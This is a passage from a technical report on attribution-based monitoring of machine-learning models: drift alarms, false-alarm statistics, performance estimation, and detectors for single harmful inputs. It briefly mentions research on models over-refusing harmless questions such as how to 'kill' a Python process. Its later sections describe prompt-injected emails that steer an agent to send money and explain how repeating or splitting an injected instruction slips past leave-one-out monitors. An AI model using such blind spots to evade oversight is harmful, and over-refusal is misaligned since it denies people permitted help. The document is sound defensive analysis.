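KernelSHAP can be much less stable than in Patel's test. Hwang and colleagues ran it five times on each input, drawing 100 new background inputs each time. For a neural network trained on their borrower data, the feature ranked first differed in 43 per cent of pairs of runs. On two smaller data sets, the feature that usually ranked first did so in 96 to 97 per cent of runs. The borrower data had ten features, which form 1,024 possible sets, and the software could use all of them, so the background sample probably caused most of the disagreement.

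The sizes of the attributions changed much less than their order. Almost none of the pairs differed by more than Hwang and colleagues' chosen reference level on a standard distance measure. This noise is therefore most likely to trigger an alarm based on rankings, such as Amazon's. These results are for single inputs, and an average over a window would be more stable if every run used the same background set.

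### Many tests, many false alarms

Suppose a monitor tests 50 features every day, and each test has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39 per cent. Over a week it is 97 per cent.

Dividing the significance level by the number of tests brings the daily risk of a false alarm back to at most 1 per cent. Each feature then needs a p-value below 0.0002 to be flagged. Patel uses Holm's procedure, which is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.01/50, the next with 0.01/49, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Neither method requires the tests to be independent, which matters because correlated features tend to raise false alarms on the same days.

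False alarms can also repeat from day to day. If the reference window happens to have an unusually low average for one feature, every live window will look high by comparison. A larger reference window reduces this error, which is similar to the error from a shared background set.

Even a 1 per cent daily risk of a false alarm means three or four days with one each year. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) recommends setting the significance level according to how many false alarms the operator can tolerate in the long run. Its monitor checks whether predicted probabilities remain accurate, which requires labels. It accumulates evidence over time to limit false alarms, but it may react late to a brief problem, or not at all.

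### Differences too small to matter

With enough data, a statistical test can detect a difference that has no practical importance. For two windows of n inputs each, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5 per cent level raises an alert when the gap between the cumulative distributions exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). This threshold is about 0.06 with 1,000 inputs per window and about 0.009 with 50,000. With 50,000 inputs, a shift of only about 0.02 standard deviations in normally distributed attributions is enough to raise an alert.

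The p-values that Mougan and colleagues found for a new correlation are tiny partly because the samples were large. The smallest, 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵³, corresponds to a gap of about 0.08 between samples of 50,000 inputs each. With 500 inputs in each sample, the same gap would give a p-value of about 0.03.

Patel found a similar problem with only 120 people. All but one of the tests comparing the effect of rounding with run-to-run variation were significant, including some in which the effect was smaller than that variation. The size of the effect was more informative. The coarsest rounding moved about 5 per cent of KernelSHAP's total attribution, but the top three features usually stayed the same.

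The standard test also assumes that the inputs are independent. Suppose 50,000 payments come from 5,000 customers who each make ten identical payments. The window then contains only 5,000 independent observations, so the threshold should be 0.027 instead of 0.009. At 0.009, the test would raise an alert about 99 per cent of the time when nothing had changed. Patel avoids this error by treating each person, not each run, as one observation.

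### Testing the reference window against itself

An operator can measure all this noise by splitting the reference window in two and computing the monitor's signal between the halves. Any difference must come from chance, because both halves contain data that the operator considers normal. This is worth doing before choosing a threshold. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a monitor of raw inputs with a fixed threshold of 0.1 raised occasional alerts before any drift began, and the alerts did not become more common as the drift grew.

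One split gives only one value, so the operator should repeat the test with many random splits. Each test should use the same summary, number of orders and background procedure as the live monitor. If the monitor draws a new background set for each window, the test has to do so too. For an overall false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the operator can divide each feature's change by its usual variation, record the largest result from each split, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these values. This accounts for both the number of features and the correlations between them.

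The parts must also match the sizes of the windows that the monitor will compare. Suppose the reference window has 10,000 inputs, the live window has 500 and a feature's attributions have a standard deviation of 0.1. Splitting the reference window into two halves of 5,000 would give a threshold of about 0.005 for the signed mean at the 1 per cent level. But the average over 500 inputs varies more, so the correct threshold is about 0.012. The lower threshold would give a false-alarm rate of 26 per cent.

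*Recursive Governance* (2026) reports a more extreme case for a monitor that compares the average embeddings of an AI agent's reasoning. With 500 reference examples and 100 live ones, a threshold set by comparing equal halves of the reference data raised false alarms about 90 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5 per cent. The solution was to set the threshold by comparing samples of 500 and 100 drawn with replacement from the reference data.

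The result is the smallest change that the monitor can reliably distinguish from noise. The operator has to decide on the smallest change that matters and set the threshold at the larger of the two. If the smallest detectable change is larger, the monitor will miss some changes that matter, and it needs more inputs or more accurate attributions. Halving the noise from sampling inputs takes four times as many inputs in both windows.

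Comparing random halves of the data does not show how much normal data vary over time, because both halves contain the same mixture of weekdays, weekends and seasons. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested a monitor that tracks the share of a safety classifier's outputs with low confidence. The share was 6.1 per cent in the data used to set the threshold and 7.3 per cent in later data without drift, and the monitor raised a false alarm in all 90 test runs. The runs were variations of a single stream, so the 90 false alarms reflect one mismatch, but that mismatch would affect a live monitor every day. As with the detector's AUC, the operator can compare past days or weeks with one another and raise the threshold if they differ more than random samples do.

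## Do attribution alarms track a real loss of performance?

A well-chosen threshold ensures that most alerts reflect a real change in attributions, but operators usually want to know whether the model has become less accurate. Attributions can change while accuracy stays the same, and they can also remain stable when accuracy collapses.

### Losses that leave no trace without labels

Concept shift is the simplest case, because it changes nothing that a monitor without labels can observe. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of new clinical guidelines, after which patients with the same features may receive a different label. A monitor with a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm therefore still has only a 2 per cent chance of an alert after such a change.

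Mougan and colleagues make the same point with a linear regression. Suppose the model f = 2x₁ + x₂ is exactly right at first, and the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The correct answer then changes to x₁ + 2x₂. The distributions of the inputs, predictions, attributions and correct answers all stay the same, but the model now explains only 60 per cent of the variance in the correct answers, down from 100 per cent.

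Attributions can help describe a concept shift once labels arrive. Mougan and colleagues trained one model to predict x₁²x₂ and another to predict x₁x₂², using features with the same distribution. The models' predictions also had the same distribution, but their attributions did not. An operator with the new labels could detect the shift more simply by measuring the old model's error. The attributions would then show which features had changed roles.

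Estimating accuracy without labels always requires an assumption about the shift or the model. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* describes several such assumptions. If the relation between inputs and correct answers has not changed, an operator can estimate the live error from the labelled reference data by giving more weight to inputs that resemble the live ones. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated, the operator can estimate accuracy from them directly. For example, if 100 payments each have a fraud score of 0.9, about 90 should be frauds.

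Such assumptions can fail without warning. Guan and colleagues describe research that followed seven models of acute kidney injury for nine years. The models kept ranking patients by risk about as well as before, but their probabilities became less accurate. Any estimate based on those probabilities would also have become less accurate.

### A shift in a feature the model ignores

Taly and Sato show that attributions can miss a complete failure even when the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. In their example, the correct answer is x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1. In the training data x₂ is always 0, so the answer always equals x₁, and the model is simply f = x₁. With a baseline of zero, two possible changes in the live data give these results:

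| Inputs, in equal shares | Average attribution of x₁ | Average attribution of x₂ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: (1, 0) and (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
| Live: (1, 1) and (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Live: (1, 0) only | 1 | 0 | 100% |

In the second row, x₂ has changed from 0 to 1 and every prediction is wrong. The attributions stay the same because the model does not use x₂. The dummy axiom, which prevents alarms over irrelevant features, also prevents an alarm here. A check on raw inputs would detect the change.

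Something similar can happen whenever a feature barely varied during training. A lender might train a model on data from years when interest rates were close to zero. The model would learn nothing about rates, so their attribution would stay at zero even when rates rose and more borrowers defaulted. If the lender had not recorded interest rates, the rise would look like a pure concept shift, and a check on raw inputs would miss it too.

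The third row is Taly and Sato's example of a false alarm. The average attribution of x₁ doubles, but the model is still right every time. Whether the alarm sounds also depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 0.5, the average value of x₁ in training, each attribution is either +0.5 or −0.5, so the mean absolute value is 0.5 in all three rows. With that baseline, Google's 2021 summary would raise no false alarm, but it would still miss the failure.

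### Scores that follow the size of a shift

Mougan and colleagues tested whether drift scores rise steadily as a shift grows. In one experiment, they increased the correlation between two features that a tree-based model multiplied together. In another, they added a growing share of people from a group that was absent from the training data. The table gives the correlation between each score and the size of the shift:

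| Drift score | New correlation | New group, logistic regression | New group, tree-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution detector | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Wasserstein distance between predictions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on predictions | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Amazon's ranking score (NDCG) | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Model uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
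| Classifier on raw inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on raw inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The attribution detector did well in both experiments, and much better than Amazon's ranking score. But it was only slightly better than the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of predictions must move to match another and requires no attributions. With a new group, the simple test on raw inputs did about as well as the detector, and Mougan and colleagues describe the difference as statistically insignificant.

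The detector's large lead over the raw-input classifier in the first experiment may have little to do with attributions themselves. The detector was a logistic regression, which mainly picks up differences in averages, and the new correlation changed the average attributions but not the average inputs. If the raw-input classifier was also a logistic regression, adding x₁x₂ as an input would probably have closed most of the gap. In the second experiment, where the new group could also change the features' averages, the raw-input classifier scored 0.95. The attributions still had a practical advantage, because the trained model had already learned the product that mattered.

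These figures measure how closely a score follows a shift, which may not match any change in accuracy. In the first experiment, the formula for the correct answer was the same at every correlation, so a model that had learned it perfectly would have lost no accuracy while the detector's score climbed. In the second, the effect on accuracy depends on how well the model works for the new group. If it is right for 85 per cent of the people it was trained on but 65 per cent of the new group, accuracy falls to 79 per cent once the new group makes up 30 per cent of the data. If it is right for 85 per cent of both groups, accuracy does not change, but the detector could report the same shift.

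The size of the detector's score is also hard to interpret. With the same tree-based model and the same kind of shift, its AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.61 depending on the type of classifier used as the detector. Mougan and colleagues say that their method cannot predict a fall in performance.

### Borrowing labels from earlier inputs

*Explanatory Model Monitoring* proposes a method that estimates the damage directly. Its researchers, most of them at Siemens, call the method Explanatory Performance Estimation, or XPE. It has four steps:

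1. Take a set of labelled reference inputs and an equal number of unlabelled live inputs.
2. Pair each live input with a reference input so that the total squared distance between the pairs is as small as possible. This is a form of optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost.
3. Give each live input its partner's label, and use that label to estimate the model's error.
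4. Restore different sets of features to the partner's values, record how the estimated error changes, and divide the total change among the features with Shapley's rule.

The result measures how much the shift in each feature contributed to the error. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, the reference input is (1, 2) with the correct answer 3, and the live input paired with it is (3, 0). Each feature's ordinary attribution changes by 2, but the prediction is still 3, so the error is zero. Whichever feature shifts first raises the squared error to 4, and shifting the other brings it back to zero, so each feature's contribution averages to zero over the two orders. XPE therefore shows no damage, while a monitor of ordinary attributions could raise two alerts.

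The borrowed labels are correct only if the shift changes the inputs without changing the right answers. Dirt on a camera lens usually satisfies this assumption, because a 4 photographed through a dirty lens is still a 4. The paper also gives a bound for cases where the assumption holds approximately. If the probability of any set of labels differs by at most ε between an input and its shifted version, and the error measure never exceeds 1, the estimated average error is within 2ε of the true one. This bound assumes correct pairs, so pairing mistakes add further error.

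On the XOR example, XPE would estimate an accuracy of 100 per cent when the true figure was zero. The closest partner of (1, 1) is (1, 0), which has the label 1, but the correct label for (1, 1) is 0. The partner of (0, 1) also supplies the wrong label.

The researchers tested XPE on four sets of small images, using eight kinds of corruption such as fog, speckles and extra brightness. They compared it with the absolute difference between the ordinary attributions of each matched pair of images, which resembles what commercial monitors track. To evaluate both methods, they restored random groups of 64 pixels to their original values, measured how the model's error changed, and calculated how well each method's scores for those pixels correlated with that change.

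| Images | Attribution difference | XPE |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.01 to 0.32 | 0.45 to 0.82 |
| Clothing | 0.00 to 0.06 | 0.58 to 0.82 |
| Organs | 0.01 to 0.12 | 0.27 to 0.81 |
| Chest X-rays | −0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.79 |

Changes in attributions were therefore a poor guide to which pixels caused the damage. However, the comparison favours XPE, because its scores come from nearly the same calculation as the test. The attribution difference also discards signs, so it cannot distinguish a pixel whose shift increased the error from one whose shift reduced it. The test concerns only where the damage lies within one image, so the attribution difference averaged over a window might still rise when accuracy falls, even if it points to the wrong pixels.

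A second test avoids some of this circularity. The researchers removed the 5 per cent of pixels with the highest scores, retrained the model and measured how much of the damage from the corruption remained. On handwritten digits, 37 per cent remained when XPE chose the pixels, while choosing them by attribution difference more than doubled the damage. On chest X-rays, 96 per cent remained even with XPE.

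The method did much worse on tabular data, which most commercial monitors handle. The researchers marked a quarter of the values in one column as missing and filled the gaps with the column's average. They compared the column's score for each record with the actual change in error. Across four data sets and two kinds of model, the correlation ranged from −0.13 to 0.10 for attribution differences. For XPE it ranged from 0.03 to 0.43, but it exceeded 0.12 in only one of eight cases. Pairing may be harder with tabular data, because a record with an average value filled in can end up closer to another person's record than to its own original. A blurred or speckled image usually still resembles its original, and more than 85 per cent of the labels borrowed for the images were correct.

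### Stable rankings and falling accuracy

Zafar and colleagues tested for the opposite failure, in which accuracy falls but attributions do not change. They trained random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which both combine many decision trees, and added noise to the test data. They ranked the features by mean absolute TreeSHAP attribution with and without the noise and compared the top of the two rankings.

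The table gives some of their results. Here the AUC measures how well the monitored model, not a drift detector, separates positive from negative cases. The last two rows involve no artificial noise and show models trained on household spending from 2017 to 2019 and then run on data from 2020.

| Data and change | Model | AUC before and after | Features still in the top five | Ranks unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
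| Artificial data, Gaussian noise | Random forest | 0.947 → 0.846 | 5 | 5 |
| Artificial data, Gaussian noise | Boosted trees | 0.960 → 0.840 | 4 | 4 |
| Household spending, uniform noise | Boosted trees | 0.854 → 0.795 | 5 | 5 |
| Crime rates, uniform noise | Boosted trees | 0.894 → 0.814 | 4 | 1 |
| Household spending, Gaussian noise | Random forest | 0.870 → 0.870 | 5 | 5 |
| Reoffending, uniform noise | Random forest | 0.708 → 0.707 | 5 | 3 |
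| Household spending in 2020 | Random forest | 0.859 → 0.845 | 5 | 5 |
| Household spending in 2020 | Boosted trees | 0.856 → 0.829 | 4 | 2 |

The first and third rows are clear missed changes. The sixth would be a false alarm for a monitor that tracks ranks, because two of the top five features changed places while the AUC barely moved. An operator would count the fifth row as a success, although Zafar and colleagues present it as a failure to detect drift. The data changed but the model worked as well as before, so an unchanged ranking was the correct result. Several of their other stable rankings also came with almost no loss of accuracy.

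Monitors may miss these changes because of how they summarise the attributions, not because of the attributions themselves. Suppose a linear model uses independent, normally distributed features with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault adds independent, normally distributed noise of the same size to each. Every feature's mean absolute attribution rises by 41 per cent, so the ranking does not change, but the model's predictions now have a correlation of only 0.71 with those it would have made from clean data. A list of the top five features would not reveal this fault, although Google's mean absolute value would.

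The experiments also show that the measured change depends on how many top features are compared. For household spending with uniform noise, the boosted trees' top five features did not change, but two features dropped out of the top ten and only half of the ranks stayed the same. A monitor based on the full distribution of each feature's attributions might have shown a larger change, but Zafar and colleagues did not test one. Their results are good evidence against using a short ranking as an alarm, but weaker evidence against using attributions in general.

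The same problem affects their findings on fairness. They shifted age and race in data used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the share wrongly flagged as likely to do so rose from 38 to 70 per cent in the protected group and from 10 to 36 per cent in the privileged group. Accuracy fell by only about four percentage points in each group. Age was not among the top five features in the TreeSHAP ranking before or after the shift, so the ranking did not reveal the harm.

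Accuracy fell so little only because the model also flagged more of the people who did reoffend. The share of people it flagged must therefore have risen sharply, and counting positive predictions would have revealed this without labels. Signed mean attributions would probably have changed too, because their sum follows the average prediction.

Zafar and colleagues propose combining TreeSHAP with three other checks: a classifier that detects changes in the inputs, an estimate of performance based on the model's probabilities, and a simple decision tree that imitates the model. The combination raised an alert in all 22 of their comparisons, including one where a random forest for credit risk had an AUC of 0.757 both before and after they added noise. They included no test in which the data stayed the same, and they acknowledge that the combination may cause too many false alarms. The order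 of the imitating tree's top five features changed in every comparison, but this may not mean the tree is especially sensitive to shifts. They retrained it on the changed data, and a single decision tree can change considerably with a new sample even when nothing has shifted.

### Earlier doubts from image models

Researchers have questioned whether attributions respond to what a model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the parameters of trained image networks with random ones. Some attribution methods produced nearly the same picture for the randomized network as for the trained one. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that some of these results came from the choice of tasks rather than the methods. The original test changes a model's parameters, which normally stay fixed between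 monitoring windows in deployment, so it matters most to operators who compare attributions before and after retraining.

A model that relies on a misleading cue can fail when the cue disappears from the live data. *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations on image models trained to rely on such cues. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know which cue to look for, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. A blur's effect is spread over thousands of pixels, so the attribution of any one pixel may hardly change. Attributions also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a cue it did not use.

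### Emergency admissions during COVID-19

Most of the evidence so far comes from shifts that researchers created themselves. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, studied a real one. They trained a tree-based model on 40,309 visits to Southampton General Hospital's emergency department to predict which patients the hospital would admit. They then tested it on 37,367 later visits from before the pandemic and 4,726 from its first wave in spring 2020.

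The model's AUC fell from 0.856 before the pandemic to 0.826 during the first wave. The 95 per cent confidence intervals did not overlap, but the drop was small. Average precision rose, but precision tends to rise when a larger share of patients are admitted, so the increase did not mean that the model had improved. When set to identify 75 per cent of admissions in each period, the model made more false predictions of admission during the first wave.

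To monitor attributions, Duckworth and colleagues divided each feature's absolute attribution by the total for that visit and averaged the results by week. This prevented the rising admission rate from inflating every feature's importance, but it would also hide a fault that reduced all the attributions by the same proportion. Three features became clearly more important around the first lockdown: respiration rate, the patient's mode of arrival, and the triage discriminator, which helps staff decide how urgent a case is. In the first weeks of March 2020, the model's accuracy had not yet fallen detectably. Duckworth and colleagues therefore suggest that attributions could prompt retraining before performance drops significantly.

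The same chart contains a likely false alarm. The importance of respiration rate had already peaked from December 2019, possibly because of the flu season, while the model's accuracy remained stable. An alert in December would have helped a hospital looking for outbreaks of respiratory illness but misled an engineer looking for a failing model. The change in attribution for mode of arrival is also ambiguous. Fewer patients walked in, so a larger share came by ambulance, and those patients are generally more seriously ill. The model was using a real difference between patients, and the change in attribution does not show that it used that difference badly.

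Simpler statistics also revealed the pandemic. The number of visits fell, the admission rate and average age rose, and staff recorded vital signs for a larger share of patients. Duckworth and colleagues did not compare how early each signal would have triggered an alarm. They also chose the three features in their chart because these had changed the most, which an operator could not have known in advance. In an emergency department, the correct answer is available soon after the prediction, so accuracy is easy to monitor and attributions are more useful for explaining a decline than for detecting it.

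This and the feature F1 at Google are two real cases in which attributions changed around the time accuracy fell, but neither provides an alarm's success rate over many windows. An operator can estimate that rate from past data once the labels arrive. Suppose accuracy fell in 10 of the past 200 weeks, and the alarm would have sounded in 8 of those 10 weeks and in 19 of the other 190. It would have caught 80 per cent of the declines, but only 8 of its 27 alerts, or 30 per cent, would have coincided with one. Repeating the calculation for a check on raw inputs or predictions would show whether attributions were worth the extra computation.

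### Dividing the error instead of the prediction

When labels are available, Shapley values can divide the model's error among the features. Lundberg and colleagues used this method to find the swapped operating rooms in their hospital data. The value function becomes

v(S) = E[L(f(x_S, X_rest), y)],

where y is the correct answer and L measures the error. As before, the features in S keep their actual values and the rest come from the background set. A negative attribution means that a feature reduces the error, and a positive one means that it increases it.

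In the XOR example, let L be 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. If the software draws x₁ from the training data, the model is wrong half the time. In the training window, the actual value of x₁ reduces the error from 0.5 to 0, so its attribution is −0.5. After x₂ changes, the actual value of x₁ increases the error from 0.5 to 1, so its attribution is +0.5. The change in sign reveals the failure, which the ordinary attributions did not show. But x₂ still has an attribution of zero because the model does not use it, so an engineer might investigate the feed for x₁ when only x₂ has changed.

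Error attributions can also reveal a pure concept shift. In the linear example, the model is f = 2x₁ + x₂ and the correct answer changes to x₁ + 2x₂. With squared error, the average attributions are:

| | x₁ | x₂ | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | −8 | −2 | 0 |
| After the shift | −4 | −4 | 2 |

The error rises by 2 because x₁ now reduces it by 4 less than before, while x₂ reduces it by 2 more. The rise in error alone would show that the model had become worse, but not that x₁ had become less useful and x₂ more useful.

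Dividing the error among the features can also expose a local fault that barely affects the total error, as it did with the swapped rooms, but this requires waiting for the labels. XPE tries to avoid that delay by using borrowed labels to estimate the error it divides, so it again assumes that the correct answers have not changed.

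## Can attributions flag a single bad input?

To stop one fraudulent payment, or one email that makes an AI agent transfer money to a stranger, a monitor has to use a single set of attributions to decide whether to flag the input before the money is sent. It cannot average out noise across many inputs.

### Rare inputs and false alarms

Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is bad, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of bad inputs and 1 per cent of good ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and 999 of the 99,900 good ones, so 90 of its 1,089 alerts, or about 8 per cent, are correct. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09 per cent.

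Published results can look much better than this because test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of bad inputs than live traffic does. Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, trained a model to recognise conversations in which a chatbot had gone along with a harmful request. Half of the test conversations were unsafe. The model detected 78.6 per cent of those and flagged 5.5 per cent of the safe ones, so 93.5 per cent of its alerts were right. If only 1 conversation in 1,000 were unsafe and those two rates stayed the same, 1.4 per cent of its alerts would be right. The model also flagged 20.4 per cent of a separate set of 587 harmless conversations written to look suspicious.

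Estimation noise and separate tests on many features add false alarms. If each of 40 independent features has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, about 4 per cent of good inputs will trigger at least one alarm. If 1 input in 1,000 is bad and the monitor detects 90 per cent of bad inputs, only about 2 per cent of alerts will come from bad inputs.

Better estimates would not solve the whole problem, because unusual attributions do not mean that an input is bad. When a customer buys a wedding ring abroad, the amount and the country may get far higher attributions than on any of her previous payments. If a thief uses her card at her usual supermarket, the attributions may look ordinary.

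### Unusual attribution patterns in classifiers

Some researchers have nevertheless scored single inputs by their overall pattern of attributions. An early example, *ML-LOO* (Yang and colleagues, 2020), is designed to detect adversarial images, which contain small changes chosen to make a classifier give the wrong answer. It computes leave-one-out attributions by changing one feature at a time, as Meta's method did.

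Yang and colleagues found that these attributions tended to be more spread out for adversarial images than for ordinary ones. For example, the attributions might be 0.02, 0.01, 0.00, −0.01 and 0.03 for an ordinary image (standard deviation 0.014) and 0.30, −0.20, 0.25, −0.15 and 0.10 for an adversarial one (standard deviation 0.20). A detector can set a threshold on the spread without knowing which pixels the attacker changed. The difference in spread is smaller for some attacks, so ML-LOO also measures the spread in the network's inner layers.

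The difference probably arises because many parts of an ordinary image support the right answer, so removing one has little effect. An adversarial image often lies close to the boundary between two classes, where small changes have large effects. But an untidy handwritten 4 that could be a 9 also lies close to a boundary, so a high spread cannot distinguish it from an adversarial image. Someone who knows how the score is calculated can also search for a harmful image with an ordinary spread.

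*GAIA* (2023) applies a similar idea to detect images unlike any in the training data, using gradients instead of leave-one-out attributions. Many gradients inside an image network are exactly zero for familiar images. Unfamiliar images tend to produce fewer zeros, which GAIA uses as one of two warning signs. The other is based on the average gradient in each of the network's channels, the separate feature maps it computes from an image.

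Both methods score how unusual an image is to a classifier. A harmful message to a language model can be ordinary text, so later work has mostly used attributions to find the part of the text responsible for an output. That work has also compared leave-one-out and gradient scores on this task, and neither did especially well.

### Choices behind a language model's attributions

A language model generates its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so whoever computes the attributions has to choose which part of the reply to explain. Suppose an agent reads an email and replies, "I have sent the money to account 4471." The sentence in the email that contains the account number would get a large attribution for "4471" but almost none for "I", because almost any reply could begin with "I". Averaging over the whole reply dilutes the large attribution. If the sentence raises the log-probability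 of one token out of ten by 5 and doesn't change the others, its average contribution is 0.5.

Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) chose the first six tokens in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, which studies why models refuse harmless questions such as how to "kill" a Python process. They divided each request into a background sentence and a question, scored the tokens with gradient-times-input, and added up the scores for each part. The question's total was much more positive in a model trained to reason about consequences than in the other versions. These totals are useful for comparing models, but positive and negative scores can cancel within a sentence.

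For an agent, the natural output to explain is the action it is about to take. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does this for agents that use tools such as email and payment systems. The monitor can therefore focus on the text that led to a payment and ignore the text that shaped the wording of a reply.

Most methods also need a baseline, here a way to represent missing text. Besides using mask tokens, a method can delete the words, which can leave a later "it" with nothing to refer to, or replace them with neutral text, which keeps the passage fluent but adds new content. Subramanian and colleagues compared two options by removing 15 per cent of the user's words from unsafe conversations. Deleting the words changed their detector's verdict to safe in 48.4 per cent of cases, and replacing every character with a space did so in 50.0 per cent. The choice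 made little difference in this test, but they tested only one detector, and both options remove the words completely.

The software also has to cut the text into segments. Scores for single tokens are noisy, and Wang and colleagues point out that the model may pay little attention to some tokens of a harmful instruction. Scores for longer segments are steadier, but fixed boundaries can split the relevant passage. If the software cuts a document every 100 tokens, a 60-token instruction that starts at a random position has a 59 per cent chance of being split. Each part may then score lower than an irrelevant segment, or make little sense to a reader.

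Shorter segments also increase the cost. With 20 segments and a model that takes a tenth of a second per run, the main options compare as follows:

| Method | Model runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1 | 0.1 seconds |
| Leave-one-out | 20, plus the original | 2 seconds |
| Shapley values from 100 sampled orders | about 2,000 | over 3 minutes |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 | 29 hours |

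Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the model's processing of a later one. They can be read from a single run, but they are not attributions in the usual sense. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that changing the weights often has little effect on the prediction. Leave-one-out measures real changes in the output and is fast enough for many uses, but it has a serious blind spot.

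### Two sentences with the same instruction

Suppose an email thread contains the same instruction twice, once in the latest message and once in a quoted reply. The probability that the agent carries it out depends on which copies are present:

| Copies present | Probability of the action |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 |
| latest message only | 0.94 |
| quoted reply only | 0.94 |
| both | 0.95 |

Suppose an input contains two copies of an instruction, and removing either one lowers the probability of the action by only 0.01. Leave-one-out then gives each copy a score of 0.01, though together they raise the probability by 0.90. A monitor with a threshold of 0.1 would flag neither copy, even though the instruction is the whole reason for the action.

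Shapley values divide the 0.90 equally, so each of the two copies gets 0.45, which is above the threshold. With ten near-identical copies, each would get about 0.09 and fall below the threshold again. As with redundant columns in a table, the monitor can remove all the copies together, but it first has to detect that they are copies, which is hard if the wording differs.

Another option is to add each sentence to an otherwise empty context. Each copy then scores 0.89. But this fails when an instruction is split across two sentences, such as one that gives an account number and one that says to pay it. Neither sentence alone would lead to the payment, so both would score near zero. Leave-one-out would give both a high score, because removing either prevents the payment.

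Harmful requests in long conversations are often spread out or repeated in this way. Subramanian and colleagues had two people mark the essential user messages in 117 conversations that both considered unsafe. They compared these with the messages selected by leave-one-out and by MTAG-Probe, a model they trained to find such messages. Both methods selected the same number of messages. MTAG-Probe's selection included at least one message that each person marked as essential in 99.1 per cent of conversations, compared with 70.9 per cent for leave-one-out. Repetition may explain part of the gap, although they did not test this.

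### Gradient-based scores

Gradient methods do not require rerunning the model for every segment. Subramanian and colleagues used integrated gradients, with 32 steps and a baseline of zero embeddings, to explain the average log-probability of the first unsafe reply. They also tested gradient-times-input. For each conversation, they measured how well the scores ranked the text that mattered above the text that did not. They had identified the text that mattered by replacing passages with neutral wording, rerunning the conversation and measuring how much less harmful the replies became.

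| Method | Correct message ranked first | Ranking of characters (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 49.5% | 0.533 |
| Gradient-times-input | 71.6% | 0.517 |
| MTAG-Probe | 83.5% | 0.944 |

The gradient methods often found the right message but not the right words within it. Integrated gradients was worse than the simpler method at finding the message, despite its axioms. The comparison favours MTAG-Probe because it learned from evidence labelled in the same way, but this cannot explain why the gradient methods ranked characters almost at random. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that gradients miss effects that are spread over a passage or have levelled off.

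Pramanik and colleagues try to correct such failures with HETA. Its score for each input token is

M × (βS + γI).

M is the token's share of the attention that leads to the output token. S measures curvature, or how fast the output's slopes change around the token's embedding, using the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. I is how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the input token is masked. The weights β and γ are both 0.5 in the main experiments.

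Pramanik and colleagues motivate the curvature term with the function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), an input of (0, 0) and a baseline of (−1, −1). The output is zero along the whole path, so integrated gradients gives both features zero. They call this a failure because raising x₁ to 2.1 would change the output. But completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, which is zero here.

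HETA would not detect that effect either, because the curvature is also zero in the flat part of a ReLU, and resetting either feature to its baseline leaves the output at zero. A smooth version of the ReLU has the same problem. For log(1 + eᶻ) at z = −5, the slope is 0.0067 and the curvature is 0.0066, so the curvature is no easier to detect than the slope. Curvature does help at the top of a peak or the bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero but the output changes in every direction.

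HETA scored far above its rivals in tests by Pramanik and colleagues. One test disturbs the input tokens according to their attribution scores and measures how much the output changes. On a task that requires linking distant words, HETA scored 10.3 with GPT-J, and integrated gradients scored 1.87. But HETA already includes the effect of masking each token, so this kind of test suits it.

Another test put a relevant passage after an irrelevant one and subtracted the score on the irrelevant text from the score on the evidence. Under the paper's definition, the scores for each input add up to 1, so the difference cannot exceed 1. The reported results for HETA range from 4.25 to 5.10, so they must use a different scale or contain an error. The results for integrated gradients are negative, between −0.28 and −0.41, which would mean that it gave more weight to the irrelevant passage than to the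 evidence, but these results may have the same problem.

HETA scores are also never negative, so they cannot show whether a token made the output more or less likely. A warning to the agent not to send money could score as highly as an instruction to send it. HETA takes more time and memory than simpler methods, especially for long texts, which makes it hard to use when an action is waiting for approval.

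### Testing attributions by removing text

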